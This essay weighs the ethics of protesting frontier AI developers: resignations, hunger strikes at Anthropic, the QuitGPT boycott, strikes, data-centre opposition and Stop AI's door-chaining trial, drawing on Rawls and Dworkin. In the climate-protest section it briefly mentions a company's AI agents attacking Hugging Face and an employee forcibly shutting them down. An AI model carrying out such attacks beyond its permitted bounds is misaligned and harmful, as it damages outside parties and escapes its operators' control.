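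For an employee, the objection is that her replacement would do the work about as well and care less about safety. The first claim is doubtful for leading researchers. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people have the know-how to pursue superintelligence, so an employer that loses one may struggle to find another. An accountant is much easier to replace. But a company may take objections most seriously from the researchers whose departure would slow it most, and they give up that influence when they leave.

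An employee can overestimate this influence, as one resignation in 2026 illustrates. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about two years later. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how a sincere belief can lead a careful company astray. If staff think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can justify one compromise after another to do so. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later still, in Zarkesh's account, came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

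The belief also gives staff a motive to think badly of competitors, because the case for racing against OpenAI gets weaker the more trustworthy OpenAI seems. Zarkesh admits to not recognising the extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

The letter doesn't prove that Anthropic has done more harm than good. Zarkesh blames the company for speeding up the race, but nobody knows how fast its rivals would have gone without it. Zarkesh also credits it with real sacrifices, such as admitting outside evaluators and moving researchers to safety work, and believes it is now in an extraordinary position to do good. Someone who has given up a career may also have a motive to think badly of the old employer. Still, Zarkesh's point about self-deception gives anyone who stays in order to do good a reason to write down in advance what would make her leave. She could write, for example, "If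 they release a model that has failed this test, I resign," and colleagues could hold her to it.

Amodei's own limit is vaguer. In his second essay on pacing, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause research and development as soon as possible and governments to seek an international deal. If he is right, a careful engineer who makes models more capable adds to the problem, no matter how good an influence she is within the company.

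Employees can also protest without resigning. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining from inside it "voice". *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, is an example of voice. Signatories give up less than they would by resigning, and they keep their access to their company's research and managers. But a company can ignore a letter more easily than a resignation, so voice is strongest when the company believes the signatories might leave. Employees don't have to try a letter before resigning, however, because the condition of last resort restricts harm to other people, and a person who resigns mostly harms herself.

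Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, quotes his claim that "almost without fail" the rivals then take more interest in that practice. Amodei is not impartial, but the mechanism is plausible, and people who turn down or leave Anthropic can use it too. An engineer who leaves over a safety test but cites "family reasons" loses most of the pressure her departure might have put on the company.

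### Hunger strikes

Going without food for weeks can kill people, and survivors may have permanent damage to the brain, heart or other organs. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners died after 46 to 73 days without food. Guido Reichstadter took vitamins and electrolytes during his 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, but these can't replace food. Starting to eat again is also dangerous, because a sudden change in the body's chemistry can stop the heart.

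Some people reach that point much sooner. Common Dreams' *Facing Imminent Death, Final Palestine Action Prisoner Ends Hunger Strike in UK* reports that Umer Khalid, a 22-year-old British prisoner, ended his hunger strike after 17 days. He said he had to choose in hospital between treatment and likely death within a day. He had muscular dystrophy and had also refused water for three days, so his case doesn't show what a healthy person can endure. Reichstadter's case doesn't either, and his survival doesn't show that a fast of that length is safe.

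On 23 November 2026, Elliot Callender, also 22, began posting daily updates on his hunger strike outside Anthropic. He was on his tenth day when Pho reported on the strike on 2 December. A second protester, Sky Parker, had joined him for a planned four days. Anthropic did not immediately respond when the journalist Wes Davis asked for comment (*A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026).

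TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions set by Callender, any one of which would end his strike. Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could halt all AI research and training and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. The strike would also end if a treaty were ratified, or if California or the federal government took executive action against recursive self-improvement in the United States. The other four conditions don't depend on the company or on AI policy: a better use of his time, a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, a collapse of civil infrastructure for more than 72 hours, or a decline in his health past limits he has set.

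The health limits are the most important of these. But hunger can impair judgement, so he would be safer if a doctor decided when he had reached them.

The delay in training Anthropic's next model is weak evidence that Callender's strike succeeded. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, a week into the strike (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, four weeks before Callender's first update (Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

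Reichstadter's fast didn't bring about a pause either, though it may have helped build a movement. It inspired Michaël Trazzi to fast in London, and in March 2026 Trazzi helped organise a march of nearly 200 people on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Futurism covered the march, which Trazzi called the biggest AI safety protest in American history. It isn't known whether the march would have been smaller without the fasts.

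#### What a sacrifice proves

The philosopher Ten-Herng Lai has analysed civil disobedience as a costly signal. A protest gets its message across when the audience finds it reliable, which they do because an insincere person wouldn't accept the hardship. Lai was writing about people who accept punishment for breaking the law, but the same reasoning applies to a hunger strike. Few people would go without food for a month to say that AI will kill everyone unless they believed it, whereas anyone can post the claim.

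Making a sacrifice for a belief signals sincerity, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. Callender sees much the same public evidence as everyone else, and he would presumably be just as willing to fast if he had misread it. Someone dying of an incurable disease could, with equal sincerity, starve herself outside the same office to demand faster progress, and Anthropic couldn't satisfy them both.

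A resignation can be better evidence because an employee may know things that outsiders don't, but a single one shows little. Anthropic reported about 5,300 staff in its filing. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 200 would resign in protest even if the company were well run, and one in 50 if it were hiding a serious safety failure. Outsiders should then expect about 27 resignations in the first case and 106 in the second. At least one resignation is almost certain either way, while a hundred would be alarming. The public would learn more from a single employee who named the failed test in a way others could check than from either number of resignations.

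#### Conscience or coercion?

Gandhi held that people should fast to reform those who love them, not to extort rights from them. His own practice was less clear. In 1932, he began a fast to the death against a plan to let India's "untouchables" elect their own representatives separately. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, still supported separate electorates, but he gave them up because he knew that if Gandhi died, many Hindus would blame his people and might attack them.

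A fast appeals to conscience when it leads its target to reconsider the reasons for a demand, and it coerces when the target has to give way while still thinking the demand is wrong. Callender's remark that a long fast would be "bad press for Anthropic" suggests he hoped at least partly to coerce the company. But bad press is a mild form of coercion, and Anthropic can answer its critics in public, which Ambedkar's followers could not safely do.

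The size of the demand matters as well. Anthropic has already warned investors in its prospectus that AI could end humanity, so in requesting a label, Callender is asking it to tell customers what it has told investors. A company could agree to that on reflection, but not to spending 80% of its revenue on lobbying because one person would otherwise starve. If it did, its policy would depend on who was most willing to die, and the patient who wants faster progress could reverse it the following month by making the same threat.

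The philosopher Candice Delmas bases a right to hunger strike on prisoners' right to resist oppression, and accepts that their strikes can be coercive. Prisoners often have no other way to make themselves heard, but a free adult in San Francisco can march, speak at hearings, organise a union or ring his representative, as Callender urges Californians to do. Callender does Anthropic no wrong by refusing food on the pavement, but he may wrong people who depend on him. The fast has little chance of changing the company and could kill him, so his allies should help him to stop and shouldn't praise him in ways that make stopping feel like failure.

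### Boycotts

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Donald Trump, and to the American immigration enforcement agency's use of OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI agreed in late February to supply AI to the Department of Defense for classified work. By early March, the organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part.

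That total included people who had only signed up or shared a message, so it isn't a count of cancellations. The app-tracking company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. A one-day jump is weak evidence of how many stayed away, and uninstalling an app doesn't cancel a subscription. OpenAI did amend the contract within days to add limits on domestic surveillance, but journalists and its own employees were also criticising the deal, so the boycott can be given only part of the credit.

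Many of those who left switched to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Switching suited people who objected to OpenAI's conduct, since it rewarded a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. But it didn't help anyone who wanted less frontier AI, because Anthropic builds it too. A campaigner who wants to slow the whole industry should ask people to leave without recommending a replacement, though fewer will probably agree.

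#### Are boycotters vigilantes?

In 2012, the philosopher Waheed Hussain argued that consumers can act like vigilantes, who punish people without authority, when they use their buying power to change policy on a disputed matter. These consumers impose their view on workers, owners and other customers outside any democratic process, and those with the most money have the most power. Hussain was not criticising people who refuse a product only to avoid involvement in a wrong.

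He allowed consumers to campaign for social change if they treated the campaign as a preliminary form of lawmaking. They would have to respect basic liberties, appeal to a reasonable idea of the common good, and listen to people who might be affected. They would also have to leave the final decision to democratic institutions, and not use the market to overturn what a legislature had settled.

QuitGPT does reasonably well on these conditions. It argued in public and deprived nobody of a basic liberty. The doubtful point is that it punished OpenAI partly for working with an elected government. Hussain's argument suggests that voters, not ChatGPT's subscribers, should decide how the army uses AI. However, no law obliged OpenAI to sign the contract, and the boycotters left the government free to buy from someone else. Trying to make every supplier refuse would have been harder to justify, because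 success would have given customers a veto over defence policy.

The philosopher Linda Radzik thinks that judging a boycott requires knowing whether the boycotters are avoiding complicity, protesting, or punishing a wrongdoer, as well as whether their complaint is sound. A person who leaves ChatGPT because she doesn't want to fund the company doesn't need proof that it has broken a rule. If she helps to organise a punishment, she should make sure that the accusation is true, that the company had a chance to answer it, and that the penalty ends once the company has put things right. QuitGPT's supporters had good evidence for the donation, which was on the public record, but a rumour that a company had hidden a failed test wouldn't have been enough to justify punishing it.

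Christian Barry and Kate MacDonald went further in 2018 and defended what they called market vigilantism. They argued that Hussain's conditions would rule out campaigns that seem plainly acceptable, especially where democratic institutions work badly or have no power over the problem. Their reply is persuasive for frontier AI, because cancelling a subscription may be the only way someone in Brazil can influence an American company.

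Hussain's worry about unequal power still applies, but less to her than to large customers. A bank that threatens to cancel a $100 million contract unless an AI company changes its policy has more influence than 400,000 people who each pay $240 a year. If the bank wants evidence that the software is secure, it is only looking after its own business. If its chairman wants the company to drop a political position he dislikes, Hussain's conditions are a good test of whether he is misusing the bank's money.

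Boycotters also owe more to people who haven't done what the boycott opposes. Pressing a small publisher to drop an AI spell-checker, to hurt the company that supplies it, puts the publisher's staff at risk for a decision they didn't make. The organisers should at least find out whether the publisher could switch.

### Strikes

Strikers withhold their own labour, but other people usually lose by it too. When Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, caterers and camera crews lost months of income. The writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. The writers had a strong case for imposing these costs because their own working conditions were at stake, the studios could grant what they asked, and bargaining without a strike had failed.

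A strike to stop frontier AI would be harder to justify if the strikers' employer couldn't meet their demand. If nurses walked out to make Congress ban the training of larger models, their patients would wait for care and their hospital would lose money, though it had no power to grant the ban. The nurses would be using patients to put pressure on Congress. A strike by engineers at an AI company would be much easier to justify, because they would be refusing to do work they consider dangerous, and their employer could stop that work.

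#### Using other people's job losses

*Automation and Its Discontents*, by Peder Skjelbred and Sterri in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, would give labour a much larger part in stopping AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested that people who want a ban on dangerous AI research should be ready to take advantage of an AI accident, when the public would be most willing to support a ban. Skjelbred and Sterri doubt that a suitable accident will happen in time. A small one might look like a fault that engineers could fix, and a very large one might leave nobody to campaign. They propose using mass unemployment instead. If AI took many jobs quickly, angry workers in many countries could demand a ban on advanced AI research, which would also protect humanity from extinction.

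The plan works only if workers suffer enough. If jobs disappeared slowly, governments could offer small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who fear AI might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income.

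They themselves call the strategy "ethically dubious". They defend it on the grounds that automation is normally a permissible way to harm people, since it promises to benefit almost everyone in the long run, and firms may replace workers if they follow fair procedures. But someone who wants automation to provoke a ban can't rely on that defence, because she means to stop the technology before many of the promised benefits arrive, so the workers would lose their jobs and then miss out on those benefits too.

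People may often use a harm they didn't cause to press for change. In 1911, 146 people died in a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York, and reformers used the public's anger to win safety laws. The reformers hadn't locked the factory doors, they would have prevented the fire if they could, and their campaign served people like the victims. A union that uses redundancies caused by AI to demand retraining, or even a ban, is doing the same thing.

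A campaigner who votes against unemployment pay so that workers will be angrier is treating them as a means to her end and helping to cause the harm she intends to use. A finance minister might oppose the same payment because the state can't afford it, but would be glad if the workers managed without it. The campaigner would be disappointed, because her plan depends on their hardship. Cappelen and colleagues draw a similar line in their reply. They propose putting more effort into getting policy changed after an accident, and say that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them.

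The plan would also require secrecy. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine dividing the AI safety movement between people who speed up automation and people who organise its victims, and they concede that the strategy might be self-defeating if it became public. Workers would have good reason to object if they learned that their allies had helped to take their jobs. A union that wants to save jobs and a safety group that wants to prevent extinction can work together if each knows what the other wants, but their coalition can't survive if one deliberately makes the other worse off.

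Labour unrest may also fail to secure a lasting ban. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in any field, and say it usually brings only delay. Their closest example is a New Jersey law, inspired by fears of automation, that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also doubt that unrest in one country would change policy in another, since American workers, for example, have little influence in China. The more widely businesses use AI, the harder it will be to remove, so faster automation could make a ban less likely even as more people want one.

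Sterri and Skjelbred add that unemployed experts could turn to terrorism, voters could support authoritarian leaders, and tension between countries could raise the risk of war. They also consider the objection that dangerous systems might appear before mass unemployment does, and reply that automation should come first because developers must sell products to keep investors' money. This reply is less reassuring after the July break-in, which involved an unreleased prototype.

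An opponent of AI can support redundancy pay and still campaign for a ban. Workers with some security may be less angry, but they are better able to attend campaign meetings.

### Data centres

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centers in the United States, counted 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, worth about $130 billion in total. These figures overstate what opponents have stopped, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a developer may build a blocked one elsewhere. They also don't measure opposition to AI, since many people at project hearings have purely local complaints.

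Opposition has also reached state legislatures, though people who live near a planned data centre don't always oppose it. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a temporary moratorium on large data centres, which would have been the first in any US state. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay, which had lost many jobs when the mill closed.

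The burdens of a data centre fall on a few people, while most of its benefits are spread thinly over many. Suppose a centre adds $200 a year to the bills of each of 10,000 neighbours, or $2 million altogether, and gives each of 50 million users a benefit worth ten cents a year, or $5 million. The total benefit exceeds the total cost, but a neighbour can still fairly object to losing $200 so that strangers can gain ten cents each. The developer could meet this objection by charging users a little more and paying the neighbours' extra costs, which would still leave a gain of $3 million. If it refuses, the neighbours are justified in trying to block the site. Their case is weaker if the developer offers full compensation and they demand more, and stronger if the centre damages their health, which money may not repair.

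The case for blocking a data centre would be weaker if it served a hospital network, and stronger if its real purpose was to train a system that might kill everyone. But a town's planning board is poorly equipped to judge either claim. Its members know about roads and water, and they answer to local voters. If they reject a centre over the danger of superintelligence and the developer builds it in the next county, the people there may be poorer and less able to object.

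That makes it hard to justify blocking a site for reasons unrelated to the site itself. The neighbours lose jobs and tax revenue that some of them wanted, and the world gets at most a short delay. A campaigner might argue that many such delays add up, as the German marches did. She would then need evidence that developers are running out of places to build, and she should still ask why this town must bear the loss. A state or national moratorium is fairer because it applies to every town and comes from a legislature that can weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers. The legislature can also repeal the moratorium if it turns out to be a mistake.

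People with different motives can honestly oppose the same site. A resident may object to the water use while a visitor from the city fears that AI could cause human extinction, and the board can hear both. The visitor acts unfairly if she hides her reason and exaggerates the water problem because that is more likely to persuade the board. If the developer agrees to recycle its water and pay for its own power lines, and the residents are satisfied, she shouldn't invent another local complaint on their behalf.

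## When may opponents break the law without violence?

On 22 February 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn and other members of Stop AI chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. Kaufmyn, then in her late sixties, had taught at a local college for 40 years. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

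Their protest was civil disobedience, meaning open, conscientious and usually non-violent law-breaking intended to change a law, policy or practice. Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, which means that breaking the law was the only way to avert a greater and imminent harm. Her legal team had also subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify, but a court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, testified for her. The jury convicted her in June 2026.

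The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on four counts, but probably only three convictions stood. The prosecutors listed the four as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) repeated the list from their statement, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* still gave it in August. But according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Kaufmyn's lawyer said that the judge had dismissed, on First Amendment grounds, the charge of interfering with a business. The prosecutors issued their statement before the sentencing, so it wouldn't reflect a later dismissal.

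The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, but each day served counted as two, so she had seven to serve from Friday 14 August. Reports of a two-week sentence and a seven-day sentence are therefore both correct. She was still in jail the following Wednesday, when she spoke to Democracy Now!, which published *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She also had to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service.

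### Why necessity is hard to prove

A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin. The cold could kill her that night, she has nowhere else to go, the cabin will keep her alive, and a broken window matters less than her life. California's standard jury instruction sets similar conditions. The defendant must show that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also have reasonably believed that her act was necessary to prevent the harm.

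The harm Kaufmyn feared was less immediate than a blizzard. Late in 2025, she told KQED that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". A danger that far away can still justify acting now if the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. If a kidnapper says he will kill his captive in a week and then leaves the door unlocked, she doesn't have to wait until the seventh day to escape. Guido Reichstadter, who put the chain on OpenAI's doors, argued similarly, comparing AI development to being pushed towards a cliff whose edge nobody can see.

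But the captive knows that the door is open today and may be locked tomorrow, while Reichstadter knows only that the last chance will come at some unknown time. That would have been just as true a month earlier or later. If it counted as an emergency, the emergency could last for years, and the condition would rule out almost nothing.

Russell's warnings met resistance in another court in 2026, when he was an expert witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying a promise to remain a nonprofit. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that OpenAI tried to exclude his testimony, calling his views "speculative" and "alarmist", although its CEO, Sam Altman, had signed a public warning about extinction. The judge told the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, according to ABC News, and barred Russell from discussing extinction scenarios,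 according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Because the case was about an alleged broken promise, the ruling is weak evidence of whether his fears are reasonable.

Altman's warnings help Kaufmyn show that her fear was reasonable. She cited his remark that the worst case would be "lights out for all of us", and a company can hardly call a protester irrational for repeating what its chief executive has said. But a reasonable fear that AI might kill everyone doesn't make it reasonable to believe that locking a door will prevent it.

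Her defence was weakest on this point. KQED reports that OpenAI's offices were closed on the day of the protest because it was a Saturday. Even on a weekday, locking a door in San Francisco would not interrupt a training run in a distant data centre. Reichstadter instead claimed that the group's blockades had "gotten attention around the world". Attention might eventually lead to a law, but only if many other people acted. The protesters could also have sought attention from the sidewalk.

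She could reply that protesting from the sidewalk was legal but inadequate, because lawful protest had not stopped the companies. Sarah Ferrell made this argument after she and others blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in April 2024 to protest against the war in Gaza. "There were no avenues left," she testified, according to Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters*. Jurors deadlocked on the most serious charges but convicted her and six others of several misdemeanours. An alternative that has failed so far may still be adequate, since most successful campaigns failed for years before they won.

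For the condition about doing less harm than one prevents, the law compares the harm done with the harm the act could reasonably be expected to prevent. This condition looks the easiest to meet, because a cut chain is trivial compared with human extinction, but the size of the catastrophe can't help the defendant if the blockade had no real chance of averting it. The prosecutors also said that the protest had endangered public safety. A chained door could trap people in a fire, though this was less likely with the offices closed.

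IBTimes UK reports that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity argument. The prosecutors' statement doesn't mention the argument, and the jury may not have considered it, since a judge can keep the defence from a jury when there is too little evidence for one of its elements. In either case, the verdict was not a finding that AI is safe.

### What climate protesters won

Climate protesters have tried similar defences more often, with mixed results. In 2008, an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists charged with damaging a chimney at the Kingsnorth coal-fired power station. The activists argued that they had a lawful excuse because they were protecting other property from climate change. James Hansen, the climate scientist who later co-wrote the estimate of deaths prevented by nuclear power, testified for them. In 2018, a Boston judge found 13 people not responsible, on grounds of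 necessity, for obstructing a gas pipeline. Prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions.

In 2021, Washington State's Supreme Court went further and let a clergyman who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil present the necessity defence to a jury. The court reasoned that a legal alternative isn't reasonable if experience shows it to be ineffective.

American federal courts have been stricter. In 1991, the federal appeals court that covers California heard the case of people who had disrupted a tax office to protest against American aid to El Salvador. It ruled that protesters who break one law to object to another law or policy can never plead necessity. The court reasoned that disrupting a tax office would not end the war, and that protesters always had a legal alternative because Congress could change its mind. The ruling didn't bind the state court that tried Kaufmyn,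 but its reasoning fits her case closely.

British juries remain hard to predict. Index on Censorship reports that one jury acquitted Mel Carrington, a spokesperson for Just Stop Oil, after she helped block departure gates at Gatwick Airport with suitcases. Eleven of the group's members were in prison at the time. Juries don't give reasons, so an acquittal may show sympathy for the defendant more than agreement that she met a legal test.

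Climate defendants have two advantages over Kaufmyn. Scientists agree far more about the harm, which is already happening, and blocking a coal train stops that day's delivery, even if another train brings the coal tomorrow. An AI protester would need a similarly direct connection between the protest and preventing harm. Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen the company's agents attacking Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, couldn't get anyone to answer the phone, and entered a locked control room without permission to shut them down. She would have had a far better defence than someone sitting outside the front door, because the harm was under way, the shutdown would have stopped it, and no lawful step would have worked in time.

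### Rawls's conditions

An act can be illegal and still morally right, so Kaufmyn's conviction doesn't settle whether she did wrong. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls treated civil disobedience as a way for a minority to tell the majority that it is violating principles of justice that both accept. The protesters break the law publicly and without violence, and they accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the rule of law in general.

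Rawls set three conditions for justified civil disobedience in a nearly just society. The injustice must be substantial and clear, by which he mainly meant violations of equal basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote. The protesters must normally have already appealed to the majority in good faith, without success. They must also consider how many other groups have an equally strong claim to break the law, because respect for the law might collapse if all of them did so. Even a protester who meets all three conditions should consider whether her act will help or harm her cause.

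Kaufmyn conducted her protest well. She acted openly, hurt nobody, and said she was "willing to accept the consequences". Her plea of not guilty was consistent with this, since arguing one's case in court respects the law. Reichstadter's conduct is harder to assess. In December 2025, police arrested him outside OpenAI for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away. But Martin Luther King Jr. went to jail for defying a court injunction in Birmingham in 1963, and few people now think he showed contempt for law.

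Rawls's demand for a clear injustice is the greater obstacle. Anyone could see that segregated lunch counters treated Black customers as inferior. But people will conclude that OpenAI is wronging the public only if they believe contested claims about what its systems might do and who has the right to accept the risk. Rawls wanted clear cases because a protest that appeals to shared principles fails if the audience can't see which principle is at stake.

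This makes his theory too restrictive for new dangers. An injustice may be unclear because the people responsible have hidden the evidence. If a company hid a failed safety test, the public could not know it was in danger, which would make the wrong worse. Protesters should then aim for disclosure, so that the public could judge the rest.

Rawls's concern about how many groups break the law in protest is easy to underrate. Within a year, activists in the San Francisco area blocked a bridge to protest over Gaza and a company's doors to protest over AI. Other groups could cite climate change, abortion or homelessness as reasons for their own blockades. If 50 groups each blocked a road on a different day of the year, the city would average almost one blockade a week, though each group alone would have caused little trouble.

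### Dworkin on nuclear protest

In the early 1980s, West Germans blockaded military bases to keep out American nuclear missiles. They said the missiles made a war that could destroy Europe more likely, while the governments concerned said the missiles would prevent one. Ronald Dworkin's essay "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest", in his collection *A Matter of Principle* (1985), discusses these protests and is the closest of the classic writings on civil disobedience to the dispute about AI.

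Dworkin wanted a theory that people could apply without agreeing about who was right. If supporters of the missiles said that disobedience was justified only when the protesters' cause was correct, they would just be repeating their support for the missiles. He therefore distinguished three kinds of conviction and asked what people may do when they hold each kind, even if they are mistaken.

Disobedience is integrity-based when the law requires someone to do what their conscience absolutely forbids. Before the American Civil War, the Fugitive Slave Act required Northerners to help return people who had escaped from slavery. A Northerner who thought this monstrous could not hand over a fugitive and then campaign for repeal, because he would already have done what his conscience forbade. He didn't have to exhaust political means first or show that his refusal would change the law.

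Justice-based disobedience opposes a policy by which the majority wrongs other people, typically a minority. Dworkin's examples included the civil rights movement and many of the protests against the Vietnam War. These protesters want to end the policy, not merely avoid taking part in it, so they have to meet further conditions. They should use ordinary politics until it offers no reasonable hope of success, and they should not break the law if that would make matters worse.

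Protesters use policy-based disobedience to oppose a decision they think is unwise or dangerous for everyone, including the majority that made it. They believe the majority has misjudged the common interest, but they don't accuse it of exploiting anybody.

Dworkin also distinguished persuasive strategies from non-persuasive ones. A persuasive strategy makes people listen to an argument in the hope of changing their minds. A non-persuasive strategy makes a policy so expensive, inconvenient or frightening that the majority gives it up without changing its mind. A sit-in can be either, depending on whether it works by getting the protesters heard or by blocking access.

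Breaking the law to persuade the majority is compatible with majority rule, because the majority still decides. It is harder to reconcile majority rule with pressure, which aims to make a policy difficult to maintain, and whether pressure can be defended depends on what opponents object to. Someone who believes that a policy violates people's rights can argue that no majority was entitled to adopt it. She may therefore resort to pressure if persuasion is hopeless and the pressure is likely to work without making things worse.

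Someone who opposes a policy only because it is unwise can't say this. Suppose 60% of a town votes for a new bridge and the other 40% thinks it a waste of money. The minority accepts that the town was entitled to decide, but thinks it decided badly. If the minority then blocks the roads until the town gives up the bridge, it imposes its own view of the common interest on people with an equal right to theirs. Dworkin could find no good principle to justify that. He thought opposition to the missiles was mostly policy-based, because it depended on whether they would deter a war or provoke one. He also doubted that blockades improved public understanding of such a complicated question.

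### What kind of protest is AI protest?

Opponents of AI make complaints of all three kinds, often together. Speaking to Democracy Now! from jail, Kaufmyn mentioned human extinction, the war in Gaza, surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. The table sorts some typical complaints by Dworkin's scheme.

| Complaint | Kind | May the objector use pressure as well as persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| "The law forbids me to reveal this failed test, and silence would make me an accomplice" | Integrity | She needs none; disclosing is enough |
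| "They are gambling with my life without asking" | Justice | Only if persuasion is hopeless and pressure is likely to work |
| "The police use this software against people like me" | Justice | The same |
| "The country is adopting AI too fast for its own good" | Policy | Hardly ever |

Kaufmyn's protest was not integrity-based, because no law ordered her to build AI or to conceal anything. If her objection is that advanced AI is a bad bet for humanity, it is policy-based. A larger possible disaster makes a policy more unwise but doesn't by itself make it unjust. Under the complaint about wrongful risk imposition, the injustice would be that the companies are exposing people to a danger they had no right to impose.

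A risk of extinction can be unfair to some people even though it falls on everybody, because some of them may have no say in the decision and no share of the profits. This is one reply to the objection that there is no oppressed minority, since those who run the companies face the risk too.

The missiles also endangered children and people in neighbouring countries, who had no vote. This suggests that Dworkin classed too much nuclear protest as policy-based. The British philosopher Richard Norman challenged this part of Dworkin's essay in a reply. Many people in the peace movement thought it immoral to threaten to kill millions of civilians, whether or not the threat kept the peace. They objected on principle, so better evidence about deterrence would not have answered their objection.

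The reply needs a limit, because almost anyone can restate a disagreement about policy as a claim about rights. Someone who thinks a tax is foolish may call it theft. One way to test such a claim is to ask whether the person would still object if the policy benefited the public overall. An opponent of frontier AI has a policy objection if she would accept the technology once its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms, but her objection is about justice if she would still want the companies to get permission from the people they endanger.

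Dworkin's theory also assumes that the protesters are resisting a majority's decision. No electorate had voted for OpenAI to build superintelligence when Kaufmyn chained its doors. Blocking a company's project therefore defies majority rule less than blocking a programme that a parliament has approved. It still defies majority rule to some extent, because elected legislatures made the laws that let the company use its building and pursue its business.

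Later critics argued that nuclear protest did persuade. From 1981, women camped outside the Greenham Common air base in England, where the government planned to keep American cruise missiles, and many went to jail for trespassing or blocking the gates. They couldn't keep the missiles out, but they made millions of people think about them. Even if a blockade adds no argument about the answer to a question, it can put the question on the news and start a public debate, which has to happen before the debate can improve.

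Stop AI can make only a modest version of this claim. Gazetteer SF reported being the only outlet at the group's press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial opened. Her jail term drew much more coverage than the blockade, which fits the idea that people pay attention when protesters are willing to suffer.

Her protest was nevertheless persuasive in Dworkin's sense. One of the group announced through a bullhorn that they would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system" (artificial general intelligence), but chaining a closed office could not prevent that. Because the building was empty, the blockade prevented no harm, which ruined her necessity defence. It also put very little pressure on anyone, which made it easier to defend morally. If the blockade had locked out hundreds of staff on a Monday morning, her legal argument would have been slightly better and her moral argument worse.

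By contrast, prosecutors said that the Golden Gate Bridge protest made people miss doctors' appointments and cost the bridge authority thousands of dollars in tolls. Its cause may have been as serious as Kaufmyn's, but it burdened drivers who had no control over the war. They could reasonably ask why the protesters had not chosen a target more closely connected to decisions about the war.

### Has the political process closed the question?

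Daniel Markovits offered another defence in his 2005 article "Democratic Disobedience". He thought Rawls and Dworkin put too much weight on rights, and so had little to say in defence of protesters who opposed nuclear weapons or global trade rules. In his view, disobedience can correct a failure of democracy. A policy may continue because a legislature never examined it, because powerful interests keep it off the agenda, or because everyone has stopped noticing it. Protesters who break the law can then force the public to consider the policy.

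This argument supports a demand for reconsideration, but not for a particular result. If the public examines the question properly and decides against the protesters, they have received what they are entitled to in a democracy. A blockade is easier to justify if the protesters are demanding a debate than if they intend to stay until deployment stops.

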